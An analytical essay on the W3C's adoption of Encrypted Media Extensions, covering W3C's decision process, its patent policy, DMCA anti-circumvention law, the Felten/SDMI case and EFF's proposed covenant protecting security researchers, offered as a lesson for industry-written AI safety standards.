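# The W3C Dispute over Encrypted Media and Its Lessons for Industry-Written AI Safety Standards

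## Web standards, copy protection and the law against breaking it

Encrypted Media Extensions (EME) is a standard that lets a web page use copy-protection software in the browser to play encrypted video. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), the membership body that publishes standards for the web, developed it between 2012 and 2017. Critics led by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US civil-liberties group, wanted W3C's members to promise first not to sue security researchers under laws against breaking digital locks. W3C published the standard in September 2017 after a divided vote, without a binding promise, and EFF gave up its membership. The dispute is relevant to AI safety standards because AI companies help write the standards for their own systems, and outsiders who test those systems for flaws may need protection from the same companies.

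### How W3C made a standard

Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the web, founded W3C in 1994 and was its Director throughout the dispute. The organization depended on membership dues. In July 2017 it had 475 members, whose annual dues ranged from $7,900 for a nonprofit or government agency to $77,000 for a large company, with lower rates in developing countries, according to *The Crisis of Standardizing DRM* (Halpin, 2017). Harry Halpin had worked on W3C's staff and resigned over EME, so he had inside knowledge but was also partisan. Each member had one seat on the Advisory Committee and one vote regardless of what it paid, so Google's vote counted the same as EFF's.

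The committee seldom voted, though. In the Process Document that applied from August 2014, W3C (2014) reserved votes for elections and formal appeals. On everything else, each member could submit one written review, which only W3C's staff could read by default, and the Director assessed the reviews as a whole. W3C revised the document almost every year, but Halpin found that the basic procedure had barely changed since W3C's founding.

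Every working group needed a charter, which fixed its mission, scope, deliverables and duration (typically six months to two years). The Director had to send each new or substantially changed charter to the Advisory Committee for review, but could extend an existing one without a review. W3C's chief executive, Jeff Jaffe, explained in *Perspectives on Encrypted Media Extension Reaching First Public Working Draft* that once a group had its scope, it had autonomy in how it met the requirements within that scope. Anyone who thought W3C should leave a subject alone therefore had to win the argument over the charter or persuade the Director later.

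A specification then went through four published stages. The first was a Working Draft, which was published for comment and implied no endorsement. The specification became a Candidate Recommendation once it had met the group's technical requirements and received wide review. The group then gathered evidence that independent programmers could implement it, and the Advisory Committee began its own review. It became a Proposed Recommendation when the Director accepted the text as good enough to become a standard, and members then had at least 28 more days to respond. Any substantive change after that point sent the document back a stage. The finished standard was called a Recommendation.

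W3C aimed to take these steps by consensus, which meant that a substantial number of participants supported the decision and nobody registered a formal objection. Silence counted as abstention. A single formal objection meant there was dissent rather than consensus, but the chair could still record the decision and let the work continue once the group had duly considered the objector's concerns. The objection then went on the public record and to the Director. W3C expected objectors to cite technical arguments and propose changes that would satisfy them. This rule was better suited to disputes over how a feature should work than to disputes over what a law would let companies do with it. The Technical Architecture Group (TAG), which advised on the design of the web as a whole, likewise had no mandate to consider W3C's organizational policy.

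At the end the Director could approve a proposal, approve it with changes, send it back or reject it. If members dissented from a Recommendation, he had to publish the substance of their dissent and his response at least 14 days before the Recommendation came out. He did not have to agree with the dissenters or the majority. Halpin called the arrangement "a sort of parliamentary monarchy". The only check on the Director was an appeal, which a member had to start within three weeks of the decision. If 5% of the Advisory Committee (about 24 of the 475 members) backed the appeal within a week of its announcement, the whole committee voted on whether to approve or reject his decision. No appeal had reached a vote before EME. Since 2023 the W3C Council has ruled on unresolved objections in the Director's place.

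### The patent policy

W3C already required the companies that wrote its standards to make one binding promise, about patents. Without it, a company could in principle help design a standard, wait until it was widely adopted, and then charge everyone for using a patented technique inside it. Daniel Weitzner, who edited W3C's patent policy, said in Computerworld's *W3C seeks royalty-free standards* that people had lost interest in contributing when the money would go to just one company.

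Under the policy that W3C (2004) adopted, each participant in a working group promised to license its "essential claims" free of charge. These were patent claims that nobody could avoid infringing while implementing the required parts of the standard. Membership of W3C alone created no such obligation. After joining a group, a participant had a series of deadlines for backing out of the promise.

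| Point in the process | What a participant could do |
|---|---|
| Joining the working group | Accept the duty to license essential claims without royalties |
| Up to 90 days after the first public Working Draft | Resign from the group and owe nothing |
| Up to 150 days after that draft | Stay in the group but name specific claims it refuses to license |
| Up to 60 days after the last-call draft | Refuse claims that only later additions to the text had made essential |
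| Afterwards | Refuse nothing further |

A company that resigned after the first 90 days still had to license its essential patents on anything in the latest draft before it left. The commitment lasted for the life of the patents, even if the company later quit W3C. Licenses had to be free and available to everyone, including non-members. The patent holder could suspend a license only if the licensee sued it over patent claims essential to a W3C standard. If a participant refused to license an essential patent, W3C convened an advisory group, which could recommend designing around the patent, ending the work or, as a last resort and with further review, accepting other licensing terms.

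The policy did not bind firms that buy up patents in order to sue over them, because those firms never join W3C. EFF considered them the largest patent threat W3C members faced. It argued that the promise was still worth having because members held so many of the relevant patents that their licenses gave developers enough certainty to proceed. EFF modeled its proposed covenant on this policy. A company would have to give up certain lawsuits to join a group writing copy-protection standards.

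### Why a copy-protection lock needs secrecy

Digital rights management (DRM) is technology that lets a publisher control what people do with a copy of a work on their own devices. A streaming service, for instance, encrypts a film and supplies the key only to software that plays the film without letting the viewer save it.

Normally, two people who trust each other share an encryption key and keep it from eavesdroppers, but with DRM the recipient is also the person the key must be kept from. To play a video, the viewer's machine must hold the key, and then the decrypted picture, at least briefly. The viewer owns the machine and can inspect its memory or alter its programs, so the publisher can only hide the key in the software or the chips and keep the hiding method secret.

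Halpin points out that consumer DRM breaks a basic rule of cryptography. Kerckhoffs' principle holds that a system should remain secure even if everything about it except the key is public. A DRM program with public source code would not stay secure for long, because any competent user could edit it to save the film. Jaffe conceded in 2013 that open-source protection schemes "could be breakable" and would depend more on social convention, and he wrote that owners of premium video did not find them acceptable. A tamper-resistant chip could guard the key even if its design were published, though the key would still have to be hidden from the person who bought the chip. Halpin described research in that direction, but in 2017 he thought it was not ready for the market.

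Security research on DRM can help users but harm film publishers. Like other software, DRM components have bugs, some of which could let a criminal into the user's computer, so users benefit when someone finds and publishes them. But explaining a bug may also reveal how the copy protection works, which would help people copy films.

### The ban on circumvention

In the United States, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 gave these locks legal backing, mainly through section 1201. The section, as it appears in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Protection and Management Systems*, contains two kinds of prohibition. Under the first, no one may circumvent a technological measure that effectively controls access to a copyrighted work. To circumvent means to decrypt, descramble, bypass or disable the measure without the copyright owner's authority. Under the second, no one may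 make, offer to the public, provide or otherwise "traffic in" technology if its primary purpose is circumvention, if it has little other commercial use, or if the seller markets it for circumvention.

A measure counts as "effectively" controlling access if, in its ordinary operation, a user needs information or a process authorized by the copyright owner to get to the work, so even a weak lock qualifies. A user can break the law without copying anything. In *The ACM Declaration in Felten v. RIAA*, published in Communications of the ACM, the computer scientists' association stressed that a person who made no illegal copies and only wanted to understand the technology could still be charged. A rival bill in Congress would have outlawed breaking a lock only when done to infringe copyright, but large content owners opposed it.

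Section 1203 lets "any person" injured by a violation sue in federal court, which can issue injunctions, impound devices and award either actual damages or a fixed sum of $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention or each device. A judge may triple the award for a repeat offender and reduce it for someone who had no reason to know that the act was illegal. The court may not impose a prior restraint on constitutionally protected speech, which limits injunctions, but an author may still have to pay for a trial. The right to sue also extends beyond film studios, and EFF believes that the company that made the lock may find it easier to show injury than a publisher whose works the lock protects. This mattered at W3C because its members included makers of DRM.

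Section 1204 adds criminal penalties for people who break the rules willfully and for commercial advantage or private financial gain. The maximum is a $500,000 fine and five years in prison for a first offense, and twice that for a later one. Nonprofit libraries, archives and educational institutions, and public broadcasters, are exempt from the criminal provisions. They can still be sued, but a court must remit damages if they prove they had no reason to know they were breaking the law. A promise among companies could cover only private suits, because companies have no power to waive criminal prosecution.

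Legislators worried that the ban might discourage legitimate research on flaws in encryption, according to a report by the U.S. Copyright Office, so they wrote an exception. Section 1201(g) lets a person break a lock on a published work during good-faith encryption research, but only if the researcher obtained the copy lawfully, needed to break the lock, tried in good faith to get permission first, and violated no other law. A court must also weigh other factors, including the researcher's training or employment, whether the copyright owner received notice of the findings, and whether the researcher spread them in a way that advanced knowledge or in a way that helped infringers. The office concluded in that report that it was too early to recommend changes.

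Two neighboring exceptions are no broader. Section 1201(f) permits reverse engineering only to make separately written programs work together. Section 1201(j) permits security testing authorized by the computer's owner or operator. In applying it, a court considers whether the tester used the results solely for that owner's security or shared them directly with the developer. Because these are factors to weigh rather than absolute duties, Halpin overstates the provision when he reads it as forcing researchers to report a flaw only to the DRM maker, even one that never fixes it. But a researcher who plans to publish cannot know beforehand how a judge will weigh these factors.

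Every three years the Librarian of Congress, on the recommendation of the Register of Copyrights, may also exempt users of particular classes of works whom the ban would hinder in lawful uses. Each exemption lasts only until the next round, when its beneficiaries have to make their case again. It lifts the ban on the act of circumvention but not the ban on tools. The National Research Council's *The Digital Dilemma* (2000) had already described the same oddity in the permanent exceptions, under which a person might lawfully break a lock while supplying the software to do it seemingly remained illegal.

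The European Union's equivalent is Article 6 of its 2001 Copyright Directive, which requires member states to provide legal protection against circumvention and trade in circumvention tools. Each state wrote its own version, and Canada and other countries have similar laws. EFF concluded that a favorable ruling from an American judge would give little assurance to researchers in other countries.

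### The threat to Edward Felten's team

An episode in 2001 showed that such a law can stop a publication without any court applying it. In 2000 the Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI), a music-industry group that was choosing copy protection for digital audio, invited the public to try to break its candidates. Four of these were watermarks, hidden signals in a recording that a player can check for. Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, and colleagues there and elsewhere defeated all four. They passed up the cash prize because it came with a confidentiality agreement, and wrote a paper that a research workshop in Pittsburgh accepted for April 2001.

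Felten then received a letter from Oppenheim, a senior lawyer at the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA) and SDMI's secretary. In *RIAA/SDMI Legal Threat Letter (April 9, 2001)*, Oppenheim (2001) wrote that one of the watermarks was already in commercial use and that disclosure "would seriously jeopardize the technology". He argued that the contest's click-through terms had authorized only an attack on the samples, so publication would expose the team to "enforcement actions under the DMCA". He urged Felten to withdraw the paper and ensure that the workshop's copies were destroyed. Copies of the letter went to the workshop's program chair, the chair's commanding officer at the Naval Research Laboratory, Princeton's general counsel and the head of Felten's department.

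On the day of the talk, Felten (2001) read a statement instead of presenting the paper. He said the reviewers had enthusiastically recommended the work, but litigation was costly, slow and uncertain regardless of the merits of the other side's case. He said the authors would not expose themselves, their employers and the organizers to it.

The team, represented by EFF, sued in June, asking the court to declare that it had a right to publish. The industry promised not to sue over a presentation at another conference, and the paper appeared there in August. In November the government told the court that scientists who studied access controls were not subject to the DMCA, and the judge dismissed the case. EFF's *Security Researchers Drop Scientific Censorship Case* (2002) reported that the researchers had decided not to appeal, although Felten said they would have preferred an enforceable ruling.

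The direct damage was a four-month delay and the cost of a lawsuit, and the threat rested partly on the contest's terms as well as the DMCA. The case papers also describe a researcher who stayed silent for longer. EFF's *Felten, et al., v. RIAA, et al* summarizes a declaration by Niels Ferguson, a Dutch cryptographer who had found severe flaws in HDCP, an Intel-developed system that protects the digital signal to a display. Ferguson would not publish the details because he sometimes traveled to the United States and feared being arrested or sued there. As a witness for Felten's side he may have been partial, but researchers have little to gain from withholding a good result, which makes his account more believable. The industry's assurances to Felten did not protect Ferguson, who would have needed a promise that covered researchers the industry had never dealt with and that he could rely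 on before he published.

### Capture and ordinary participation

Besides warning of the legal risk, some of EME's opponents charged that a few companies had steered W3C to serve their own purposes. This is usually called capture, which means steering a rule or standard toward the interests of those it should constrain, at the public's expense. The term describes both a result and how it came about, so industry participation alone does not establish capture.

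Industry has good reasons to take part in writing web standards. Browser makers know what will work in a browser, and a standard they decline to implement has no practical effect. W3C's rules also called for evidence of working implementations. By Halpin's preliminary count, 53% of the participants in the group that wrote EME, excluding invited experts, came from browser and DRM makers, and 4% came from civil society. Even if these figures are exact, they show only that participation was lopsided, which is a reason to examine the group's decisions more closely. A charge of capture also requires evidence that a decision favored those companies and harmed the public, and some reason to think that a more balanced body would have decided differently. The term needs some care when applied to EME, because a technical interface imposes few duties on the firms that write it, whereas a safety standard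 is meant to constrain them.

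## How encrypted video entered the web's standards, 2011–2014

Before EME, streaming services relied on plug-ins, separate programs that run inside a browser, to play Hollywood films. The main ones were Adobe's Flash and Microsoft's Silverlight, which both contained DRM. HTML5, the version of the web's page language then in development, had a video element that let a page play video directly, but it offered no copy protection.

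Netflix used Silverlight, a Microsoft browser plug-in, to play video on PCs and Macs. In *HTML5 Video at Netflix*, Park and Watson (2013) gave the company's reasons for needing a replacement. Microsoft had announced that it would end support for Silverlight in 2021. Customers had to install the plug-in to watch anything, and some refused because they thought plug-ins endangered their security and privacy. Safari on Apple's mobile devices and one mode of Internet Explorer on Windows 8 did not run plug-ins.

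Besides protecting films, the Flash and Silverlight plug-ins each provided a programming environment, a graphics system and networking functions, as Mozilla (2014), the maker of the Firefox browser, pointed out. HTML5 was taking over nearly all of the plug-ins' functions, leaving DRM as the main one.

### The proposal and the charter

W3C's Web and TV Interest Group began working on this gap in 2011 and brought a requirement for "content protection" to the HTML Working Group, which was writing HTML5. Netflix drafted its own proposal, then replaced it with a joint one, EME, which David Dorwin of Google, Adrian Bateman of Microsoft and Mark Watson of Netflix presented to the group on February 21, 2012. Bateman (2012) wrote in the covering email that many content providers could not move to the web because HTML lacked "robust content protection". Makers of consumer electronics already used HTML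 for video, but each tied its protection to its own devices. The three companies hoped a common solution would reduce this fragmentation.

Half an hour later Ian Hickson, who edited the HTML specification, replied that the proposal was "unethical" and would not provide robust protection anyway (Hickson, 2012). In an exchange quoted by Pritchard (2012), Watson said the proposal described how to communicate with a protection system but not the system itself. Henri Sivonen, a browser developer, objected that without such a description the standard would not deliver interoperability or a level playing field for competitors.

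Leaving the DRM system out of the standard solved an old problem for W3C. W3C had held a workshop on DRM in 2001, but according to Halpin, the many patents on DRM systems had stood in the way of a standard. With EME, W3C's royalty-free patent policy had to cover only the interface.

Work on EME began without a new charter. Halpin explains that the HTML group, unlike other W3C groups, could extend its specification without going back to the members, and that its co-chair, Paul Cotton of Microsoft, approved EME as one such extension. The members therefore didn't get to decide early on whether W3C should work on the subject.

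That argument began in January 2013, when the chairs asked the group to agree to publish EME as a first public Working Draft. Several participants objected that the work was out of scope, and the chairs, who came from Microsoft, Apple and IBM, asked W3C's staff for a ruling. On February 8, Le Hegaret (2013) replied for the staff that the charter allowed the group to write "APIs for the manipulation of linked media", and that this covered extensions to the video element. (An API, or application programming interface, is a set of commands through which one program uses another.) He said the ruling was not an endorsement of EME's technical approach. When a participant complained that no message bore the Director's name, Jaffe (2013) explained that Le Hegaret had asked Berners-Lee, who had said the work was in scope.

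The charter that Le Hegaret cited dated from 2007, five years before EME. It could show that an interface for playing media belonged with the HTML group, but many objectors were asking whether an interface to DRM belonged at W3C. W3C's *Digital Rights Management*, an archived wiki page of arguments from the mailing lists, quotes one objector making this complaint. The page is hostile to EME in its own commentary, but it also quotes the chairs, who took the ruling to mean that the work was consistent with W3C's principles. The chairs declared that the call for consensus had failed and said that next time they would consider only concrete objections filed as bugs. The draft came out in May 2013.

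W3C meanwhile drew up a new charter that listed "supporting playback of protected content" among the group's tasks. EFF filed a formal objection to it, its first act as a full member. On September 30, Le Hegaret (2013) announced Berners-Lee's approval of the charter and reported five formal objections, four concerning an experiment with copyright licenses for specifications and only one concerning protected content. Two days later, Cotton (2013) ruled that the charter had settled the question of scope, and the group resolved to publish another draft. Cotton postponed a separate formal objection to EME itself until a later stage.

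According to Jaffe, the draft charter mentioned neither DRM nor EME. Sivonen asked him in June what "content protection" could mean if not DRM, and Jaffe (2013) gave four examples of what the group might propose:

- A complete closed DRM system, which would violate W3C's policies.
- A password system, which would comply with the policies but probably not satisfy the Interest Group.
- Open-source DRM that relied on users not to break it, which the Interest Group might also reject.
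- An open interface to closed modules, which was EME.

The group was formally free to choose a proposal, but W3C's policies and the film owners' demands left EME as the only realistic candidate. In November Jaffe (2013) was still telling critics, correctly, that the Director had not reviewed or approved EME. The Director had approved only work on the subject, but EME was the only proposal that had made any headway.

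Several later accounts give the wrong dates. The archived email is from February 2012, but Mozilla placed the proposal in 2013, and Streaming Media's *W3C Announces Publication of EME as a Recommendation or Web Standard* also says W3C's work started that year. According to a note in the charter, reproduced in SuikaWiki's *HTML Media Extensions Working Group*, the HTML group kept the work and changed its name only on December 2, 2015, when its other tasks had ended or moved elsewhere. Halpin, however, writes that W3C moved EME into a separate working group in 2013. The note implies that members reviewed protected content that year as one item in the charter for all of HTML, with no separate EME charter that they could have rejected without holding up the rest.

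### How a browser plays a rented film

Suppose a customer rents a film online and presses Play. The service has already encrypted the film with Common Encryption, a published method that uses a standard cipher. The file lists the ID of each decryption key but does not contain the keys. The content decryption module (CDM), the DRM component in or attached to the browser, must obtain the keys. The steps below follow the later version of the interface. The 2012 draft used different commands for much the same sequence.

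1. The browser starts reading the file and finds encrypted data. It sends the page's own program, written in JavaScript, an "encrypted" event with initialization data from the file, such as the key's ID. EME specifies the event, while the file format determines what the data look like.
2. The page asks the browser for access to a key system, EME's term for a particular DRM product or other decryption method. It gives the system's name and the video formats it needs. If the browser does not support that system, the page can ask for another. EME specifies the request, but browser makers and DRM vendors decide which systems each browser has.
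3. The page connects the key system to the video and opens a session, which links a license request to the keys that come back. EME specifies this step.
4. The CDM uses the initialization data to write a license request, and the browser passes it to the page as a message. EME specifies how the message travels, but the vendor decides what is in it.
5. The page forwards the message to a license server. The server can check that the customer has paid and that the rental has not expired, and then returns a license containing the key in a form meant for the CDM. The vendor and the film service control the server and its rules.
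6. The page hands the license to the CDM through the session. EME specifies the command. The vendor determines how the CDM reads the license and extracts the key.
7. The CDM decrypts the film. Depending on the product, it gives decoded frames to the browser or works directly with the display hardware. The vendor controls how it does this and how it stops the viewer from copying the key or the decrypted film.

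Watson (2014) said two parts of this process were proprietary: how the key gets into the "black box", and how the box keeps the key and the decrypted film from getting out. The industry calls the second part robustness. These two parts make the system DRM, and EME doesn't describe either of them.

Routing messages through the page gave browsers some control. In a March 2015 draft, W3C (2015) barred the CDM from making its own network requests and required all license messages to pass through the page. The only exception was for certain messages used in individualization, the process that sets up a particular copy of the CDM. A browser could therefore see where a license request went but could not necessarily read it, because the contents were opaque to EME.

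Common Encryption let a service use one encrypted copy of a film with several DRM products. The service still needed a license server for each product, because the products' CDMs requested keys in incompatible ways. By 2017 Microsoft's browsers supported only its own PlayReady, Chrome only Google's Widevine and Safari only Apple's FairPlay, according to Copyright and Technology's *W3C Approves Encrypted Media Extensions as Web Standard*. The site argued that Netflix gained from this complexity because it could handle every combination and smaller rivals could not. Mozilla had said in 2014 that independent publishers could avoid the problem by not using DRM. That helped publishers who owned their videos, but not small services that wanted to license studio films.

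### Clear Key

Clear Key was the only key system that every conforming browser had to support. The page gives the browser the decryption key in readable form. The encryption protects the film from someone who obtains only the encrypted file. Developers can implement Clear Key from the published text, in open-source software, without a DRM vendor's permission. It also gave browser makers a common system for testing the interface.

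Clear Key does not meet the studios' demands because a viewer can find the key in the page's code and then copy the film. A browser that supports only Clear Key conforms to the standard but cannot play a film whose owner requires stronger protection.

To play that film, the browser's developer also needs a CDM that the film's distributor will accept. In its formal objection, EFF contrasted this with the rest of the web, where a developer could look up the technical details and build a fully working browser. With EME, EFF argued, the developer would have to negotiate with other companies and accept limits on what the browser could do.

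### Whether EME is DRM

EME's backers said from the start that it was not DRM. Their first draft, *Added initial proposal for encrypted-media* (Bateman, 2012), stated that "No 'DRM' is added to the HTML5 specification". In March 2013, the EFF (2013) compared this claim to saying "we're not vampires, but we are going to invite them into your house".

The backers' statement was literally true. EME contained no secret algorithm and required only Clear Key. It was also an optional document separate from HTML5, so a browser could implement all of HTML5 without EME.

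But nobody involved expected services to use EME mainly with Clear Key. Less than two weeks after the proposal, Watson (2012) wrote that he expected Microsoft and Google to build CDMs based on PlayReady, Widevine and similar products. In 2014 he said that EME's main purpose had always been to give DRM systems a common interface, and that nobody could claim to have doubted it. EFF argued that the web already had standards for other kinds of protection, such as passwords to control access and encryption to protect data in transit. On that view, EME added only a way to restrict what viewers did with a film after receiving it.

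Supporters replied that other web standards also relied on things they did not define. The video element does not specify a video format, and the geolocation interface does not specify how a device finds its position. Watson made the same point about the object element, which loads plug-ins. He was right that a standard can stop at an interface. But existing web pages can immediately use a new way of finding a device's position, while a new CDM that follows the standard cannot play a studio's film unless a license server sends it keys. "EME is not DRM" is therefore accurate about the document but misleading about W3C's work, which standardized the web's connection to DRM. When a reader asked how EME improved on plug-ins, Jaffe conceded on W3C's blog that "there would still be a proprietary plug-in". He said the advantage, according to the proposers, was an interoperable way to see free and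 protected content in the same browser.

Although EME contained no legal terms, some of its users also wanted CDMs to be protected by the law against circumvention. The wiki page quotes the BBC as saying it was unlikely to use any mechanism unless it was secure enough to allow legal action against people who bypassed it.

### Whether the films would have been locked anyway

W3C mainly argued that it could not keep DRM off people's computers. Jaffe predicted that without content protection, owners of premium video would withhold it from the open web and offer it only through apps or locked-down devices. In W3C's *On Encrypted Video and the Open Web*, published after the charter decision, Berners-Lee wrote that W3C "does not and cannot dictate what browsers or content distributors can do". He thought that if services were going to use DRM anyway, it was better to discuss it openly and put it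 in a browser, which could be open source and run on a general-purpose computer. He said that nobody liked DRM as a user and asked what programmers could "ask in return" for considering it, but he did not make approval of the charter depend on an answer.

Events supported him on the first point. Netflix was already using EME on a Samsung Chromebook by April 2013, a month before W3C published the first public draft of the specification. Google and Microsoft made both browsers and DRM, so they could connect the two without W3C's permission.

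EFF doubted that studios would stay away. It recalled that when the entertainment industry wanted copy controls on US digital television, known as the broadcast flag, Viacom had said it would not provide high-definition programs without them. Viacom provided the programs anyway, though the controls never took effect. Record labels had likewise insisted on DRM for music downloads but later sold files without it.

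The music example gives EFF only limited support, because labels still required DRM for subscription services, as Mozilla noted, and Netflix was a subscription service. Watson wrote that its business was based on "very transient content", which customers could lose when they canceled or when Netflix's own license expired. The television example shows that rights holders sometimes bluff. But studios in 2013 could reach viewers through apps and set-top boxes, so their threat to avoid browsers was more credible than a broadcaster's threat to avoid broadcasting.

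After the charter decision, EFF also predicted that DRM vendors, streaming services and browser makers would advertise "content protection" that complied with W3C standards, and that other rights holders would then ask for the same treatment. Font companies had tried to get DRM-like controls for web fonts five years earlier and failed. EFF said a W3C community group now wanted to hide the code of web applications, photographers wanted to lock images, and publishers had long wanted DRM for text. EFF urged W3C to adopt a policy on how much control of a browser it would let others take from the user. It also suggested postponing the work while the United States and the European Union considered copyright reform.

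The Free Software Foundation (FSF), which campaigns for software that users may study and change, led a petition against EME that had, according to one signatory, about 26,000 signatures. Jaffe described the FSF as holding, on principle, that DRM's harm to the web outweighed the reasons for accommodating it. EFF shared the FSF's concern that usage controls would always exclude free and open-source systems.

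Both organizations thus objected to W3C lending its name to a component that users could not inspect. The argument that films would be locked anyway is a weak reply, because it explains why DRM would reach browsers but not why W3C had to standardize the connection. A better reply was that a standard could limit what the DRM component did. Watson said EME had aimed for a "minimal" black box, much smaller than Flash or Silverlight. Watson (2017) later said the most important thing about EME was that it moved responsibility for DRM from content providers to browser makers, because browser makers had strong reasons to protect their users. EFF acknowledged that the strongest case for EME was that it would be no worse than existing plug-ins, but feared that building DRM into web standards would spread it to more kinds of content.

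Even with a smaller black box, films were unavailable on some systems. In early 2014 the TAG drafted a principle that anyone authorized to view content must be able to view it on the platform of their choice. Watson replied that film licenses limited the permitted platforms, so nobody on another platform could be authorized. He wrote that whether licensors should be allowed to set such limits was a legal, social and political question, not one of technical architecture.

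### Mozilla's reversal

Mozilla held out longest of the major browser makers. Its chief technology officer, Eich (2013), complained in *The Bridge of Khazad-DRM* that W3C apparently would not specify the CDM, so each browser might end up with a different system. But he also wrote that Mozilla would not deny its users Hollywood films, because it would probably lose market share and be left without a product through which to pursue its mission.

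On May 14, 2014, Mozilla announced that Firefox would support EME. Its chairwoman, Mitchell Baker, wrote in *DRM and the Challenge of Serving Users* that the new system had "the same deep flaws" as the old one. But Google, Microsoft and Apple had already implemented it, and the plug-ins that Firefox users relied on would soon be gone. Netflix made up a third of North American internet traffic during the evening peak, and Mozilla expected many people to change browsers if Firefox could not play it.

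Mozilla had faced a similar situation with H.264, a patented video format that it had declined to support. Websites kept using the format, sending the same videos to Firefox through Flash or Silverlight, and in 2012 Mozilla decided to support it. For films, Mozilla would have preferred watermarking, which marks each copy to identify the customer and discourages illegal sharing without tying the film to one device, but it concluded that it could not change the industry alone.

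If the user agreed, Firefox would download a CDM from Adobe and run it inside a sandbox, a restricted environment whose code Mozilla would publish. The CDM would have no access to the hard drive or the network. DRM systems usually collect details about a computer to tie a film to it, but the sandbox would instead supply a different identifier for each website, to make it harder to track people across sites.

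This design showed that a browser maker could confine a CDM more tightly than it could a plug-in. But the CDM would not run in a modified sandbox. Outside developers could read the sandbox's code and compile an identical copy, but they needed an arrangement with Adobe to play protected films in a version they had changed.

Sullivan (2014), the FSF's executive director, replied on W3C's media mailing list the same day with links to criticism from the FSF, EFF and the writer Cory Doctorow. Techdirt's *And Here We Go* at least credited Mozilla with admitting that this was DRM.

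Mozilla's decision is good evidence that DRM would have reached browsers without W3C's approval. Mozilla disliked DRM and could have kept it out of its major browser, but it gave in, citing its competitors' products and the studios' demands rather than any duty to follow a standard. However, it decided after its main rivals had shipped EME, so its decision is weaker evidence of what W3C could have obtained from those rivals in 2012, when they were asking W3C to take up their first draft.

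Mozilla had also said that users and security researchers must be able to see and audit all the code in a browser. In Firefox they could now examine everything except the CDM. In the United States, a researcher who took the CDM apart to look for flaws might face a lawsuit under section 1201.

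## The proposed promise not to sue security researchers, 2015–2016

In November 2015, W3C's Technical Architecture Group (TAG) discussed this legal risk at a special session. Cory Doctorow, then working with EFF, had been calling for a "non-aggression covenant", a binding promise by companies not to use anti-circumvention law against people who studied or reimplemented EME. According to W3C's *Assuring a Strong and Secure Web Platform* (2015), the TAG thought his concern about EME pointed to a larger architectural issue. It resolved that the web was secure because so many people could continually test its designs and implementations, and that W3C policy should ensure that "such broad testing and audit continues to be possible".

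The resolution did not mention lawsuits, DRM or a covenant, so people on both sides could support it. W3C wrote in June 2016 that TAG statements "have policy weight" and that Berners-Lee co-chaired the group. The members still had to decide whether carrying out the resolution required a binding rule.

### The text of EFF's covenant

EFF drafted its covenant for the charters of W3C groups that worked on DRM. It would have bound everyone who took part in such a group, including member companies, W3C staff, invited experts and members of the public, but not member companies that stayed out of the group. It applied to any group whose specification provided, required or recommended a DRM system, or provided "a substantial component" of one. EFF could therefore apply the covenant to EME without first having to show that EME was DRM.

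Each participant would promise "irrevocably" not to bring or join a suit under section 1203, the part of the DMCA that lets private parties sue, or under similar law in any other country. A company could not take the promise back after a researcher had embarrassed it. The promise also protected "any person", so it did not depend on a researcher's credentials or on an attempt to get permission first. The DMCA's own exception for encryption research takes account of both. The covenant covered suits over three kinds of acts:

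- Circumventing any implementation of the specification.
- Publishing an implementation that did not comply with the specification.
- Publishing or disclosing a vulnerability in the specification or in any implementation of it.

EFF added a sentence preserving rights holders' other powers to police their copyrights. In a letter to members of the Advisory Committee, EFF listed trade secrecy, breach of contract and tortious interference (wrongfully disrupting someone's business dealings) among the claims that would survive. A company might therefore still have sued a researcher for breaking license terms that banned reverse engineering. Prosecutors could still have brought criminal charges, and companies outside the group could have sued.

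The word "implementation" was a weak point in the promise. EME described an interface, and its backers had always said that the CDM behind it was a separate product. A DRM vendor could have argued that its CDM was not an implementation of EME. If that argument had succeeded, the promise would not have covered the component that researchers most needed to examine.

Companies could also have avoided the promise by leaving the group. EFF's FAQ explained that members who disliked the new charter could do so, and that their earlier contributions would remain in the specification. The patent policy was stricter, because a company that resigned late still owed licenses on the latest draft.

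### Four cases

Suppose a researcher finds that a browser's CDM lets a malicious website read the user's files, and publishes the details. If the CDM counts as an implementation, the covenant covers both publishing the flaw and breaking any lock to find it. A participating company could not sue under section 1203 even if the researcher had not warned it first. A film studio outside the group could still try to sue, although EFF thought the studio would generally have to show that someone had breached its own copyrights.

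A startup might write a player that shows a streaming service's films without an approved CDM and lets subscribers record them to watch later. The covenant's clause on implementations covered software that did not comply with the specification, although Willis (2016), in *Fighting DRM in HTML, again*, wrote that the covenant would protect makers of software that did. A compliant player would have needed protection only if it bypassed someone's lock, and the clause on circumvention covered that. Participants could still sue the startup for copyright infringement or for taking trade secrets.

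EFF cared about this case because EME let a film service refuse any browser without an approved CDM. Doctorow (2016) compared this power with pop-up advertising. Advertisers had pressed a publisher he owned to accept pop-ups, and the publisher could refuse because more and more browsers blocked them. He thought the blockers might not have succeeded if websites had been able to turn away every browser that could block pop-ups and the law had stopped developers from getting around the refusal.

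EFF gave the example of a tool that shifts a film's colors for color-blind viewers. No statute forbids changing the colors, EFF wrote, but a developer who has to bypass EME to do it gives the company a right to sue. If the tool makes no infringing copy and breaks no contract, the anti-circumvention claim may be the only one the company has. The covenant would therefore have made more difference for such a tool than in the other cases.

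Not everyone at W3C accepted that EME created a problem for disabled viewers. Charles McCathie Nevile (Chaals, 2017), of the Russian search company Yandex, replied to Doctorow that accessibility experts had assessed the technology for years and found no problem, though he suspected the truth lay somewhere between the two positions. The experts he cited and EFF may have been answering different questions, since a system can carry captions and still stop an outsider from building a tool that alters the picture.

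In the last case, a man breaks the encryption on films and sells copies. The covenant has no exception for infringers, so a participating company would lose its anti-circumvention claim even against him. But the company could still sue him for copyright infringement, and prosecutors could still charge him.

### Objections to the covenant

Some of EME's supporters thought the covenant unnecessary because the DMCA did not apply to EME. In a September 2016 email thread with Watson of Netflix, David Singer, who managed software standards at Apple, wrote that EME was "just an interface" and gave no rights to anyone. Halpin argued that the DMCA would cover at least Clear Key, the simple system that every conforming browser had to include. Watson (2016), who noted that he was not a lawyer, thought one could argue that Clear Key was not an "effective" protection measure because the key was available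 in the clear. That argument is uncertain because, under the statute, a measure can count as effective without being hard to defeat.

EFF said that its lawyers had long experience with such threats and expected claims over EME. Settling the question in court could take up to a decade. EFF argued that if the companies were right about the law, they would lose nothing by agreeing to the covenant.

This reply was good only for the interface. A CDM was plainly DRM, so if the covenant covered CDMs, their makers would be giving up a legal claim that might well succeed. Singer's argument had the same limitation, because a researcher looking for dangerous flaws would want to take apart the CDM as well as the interface.

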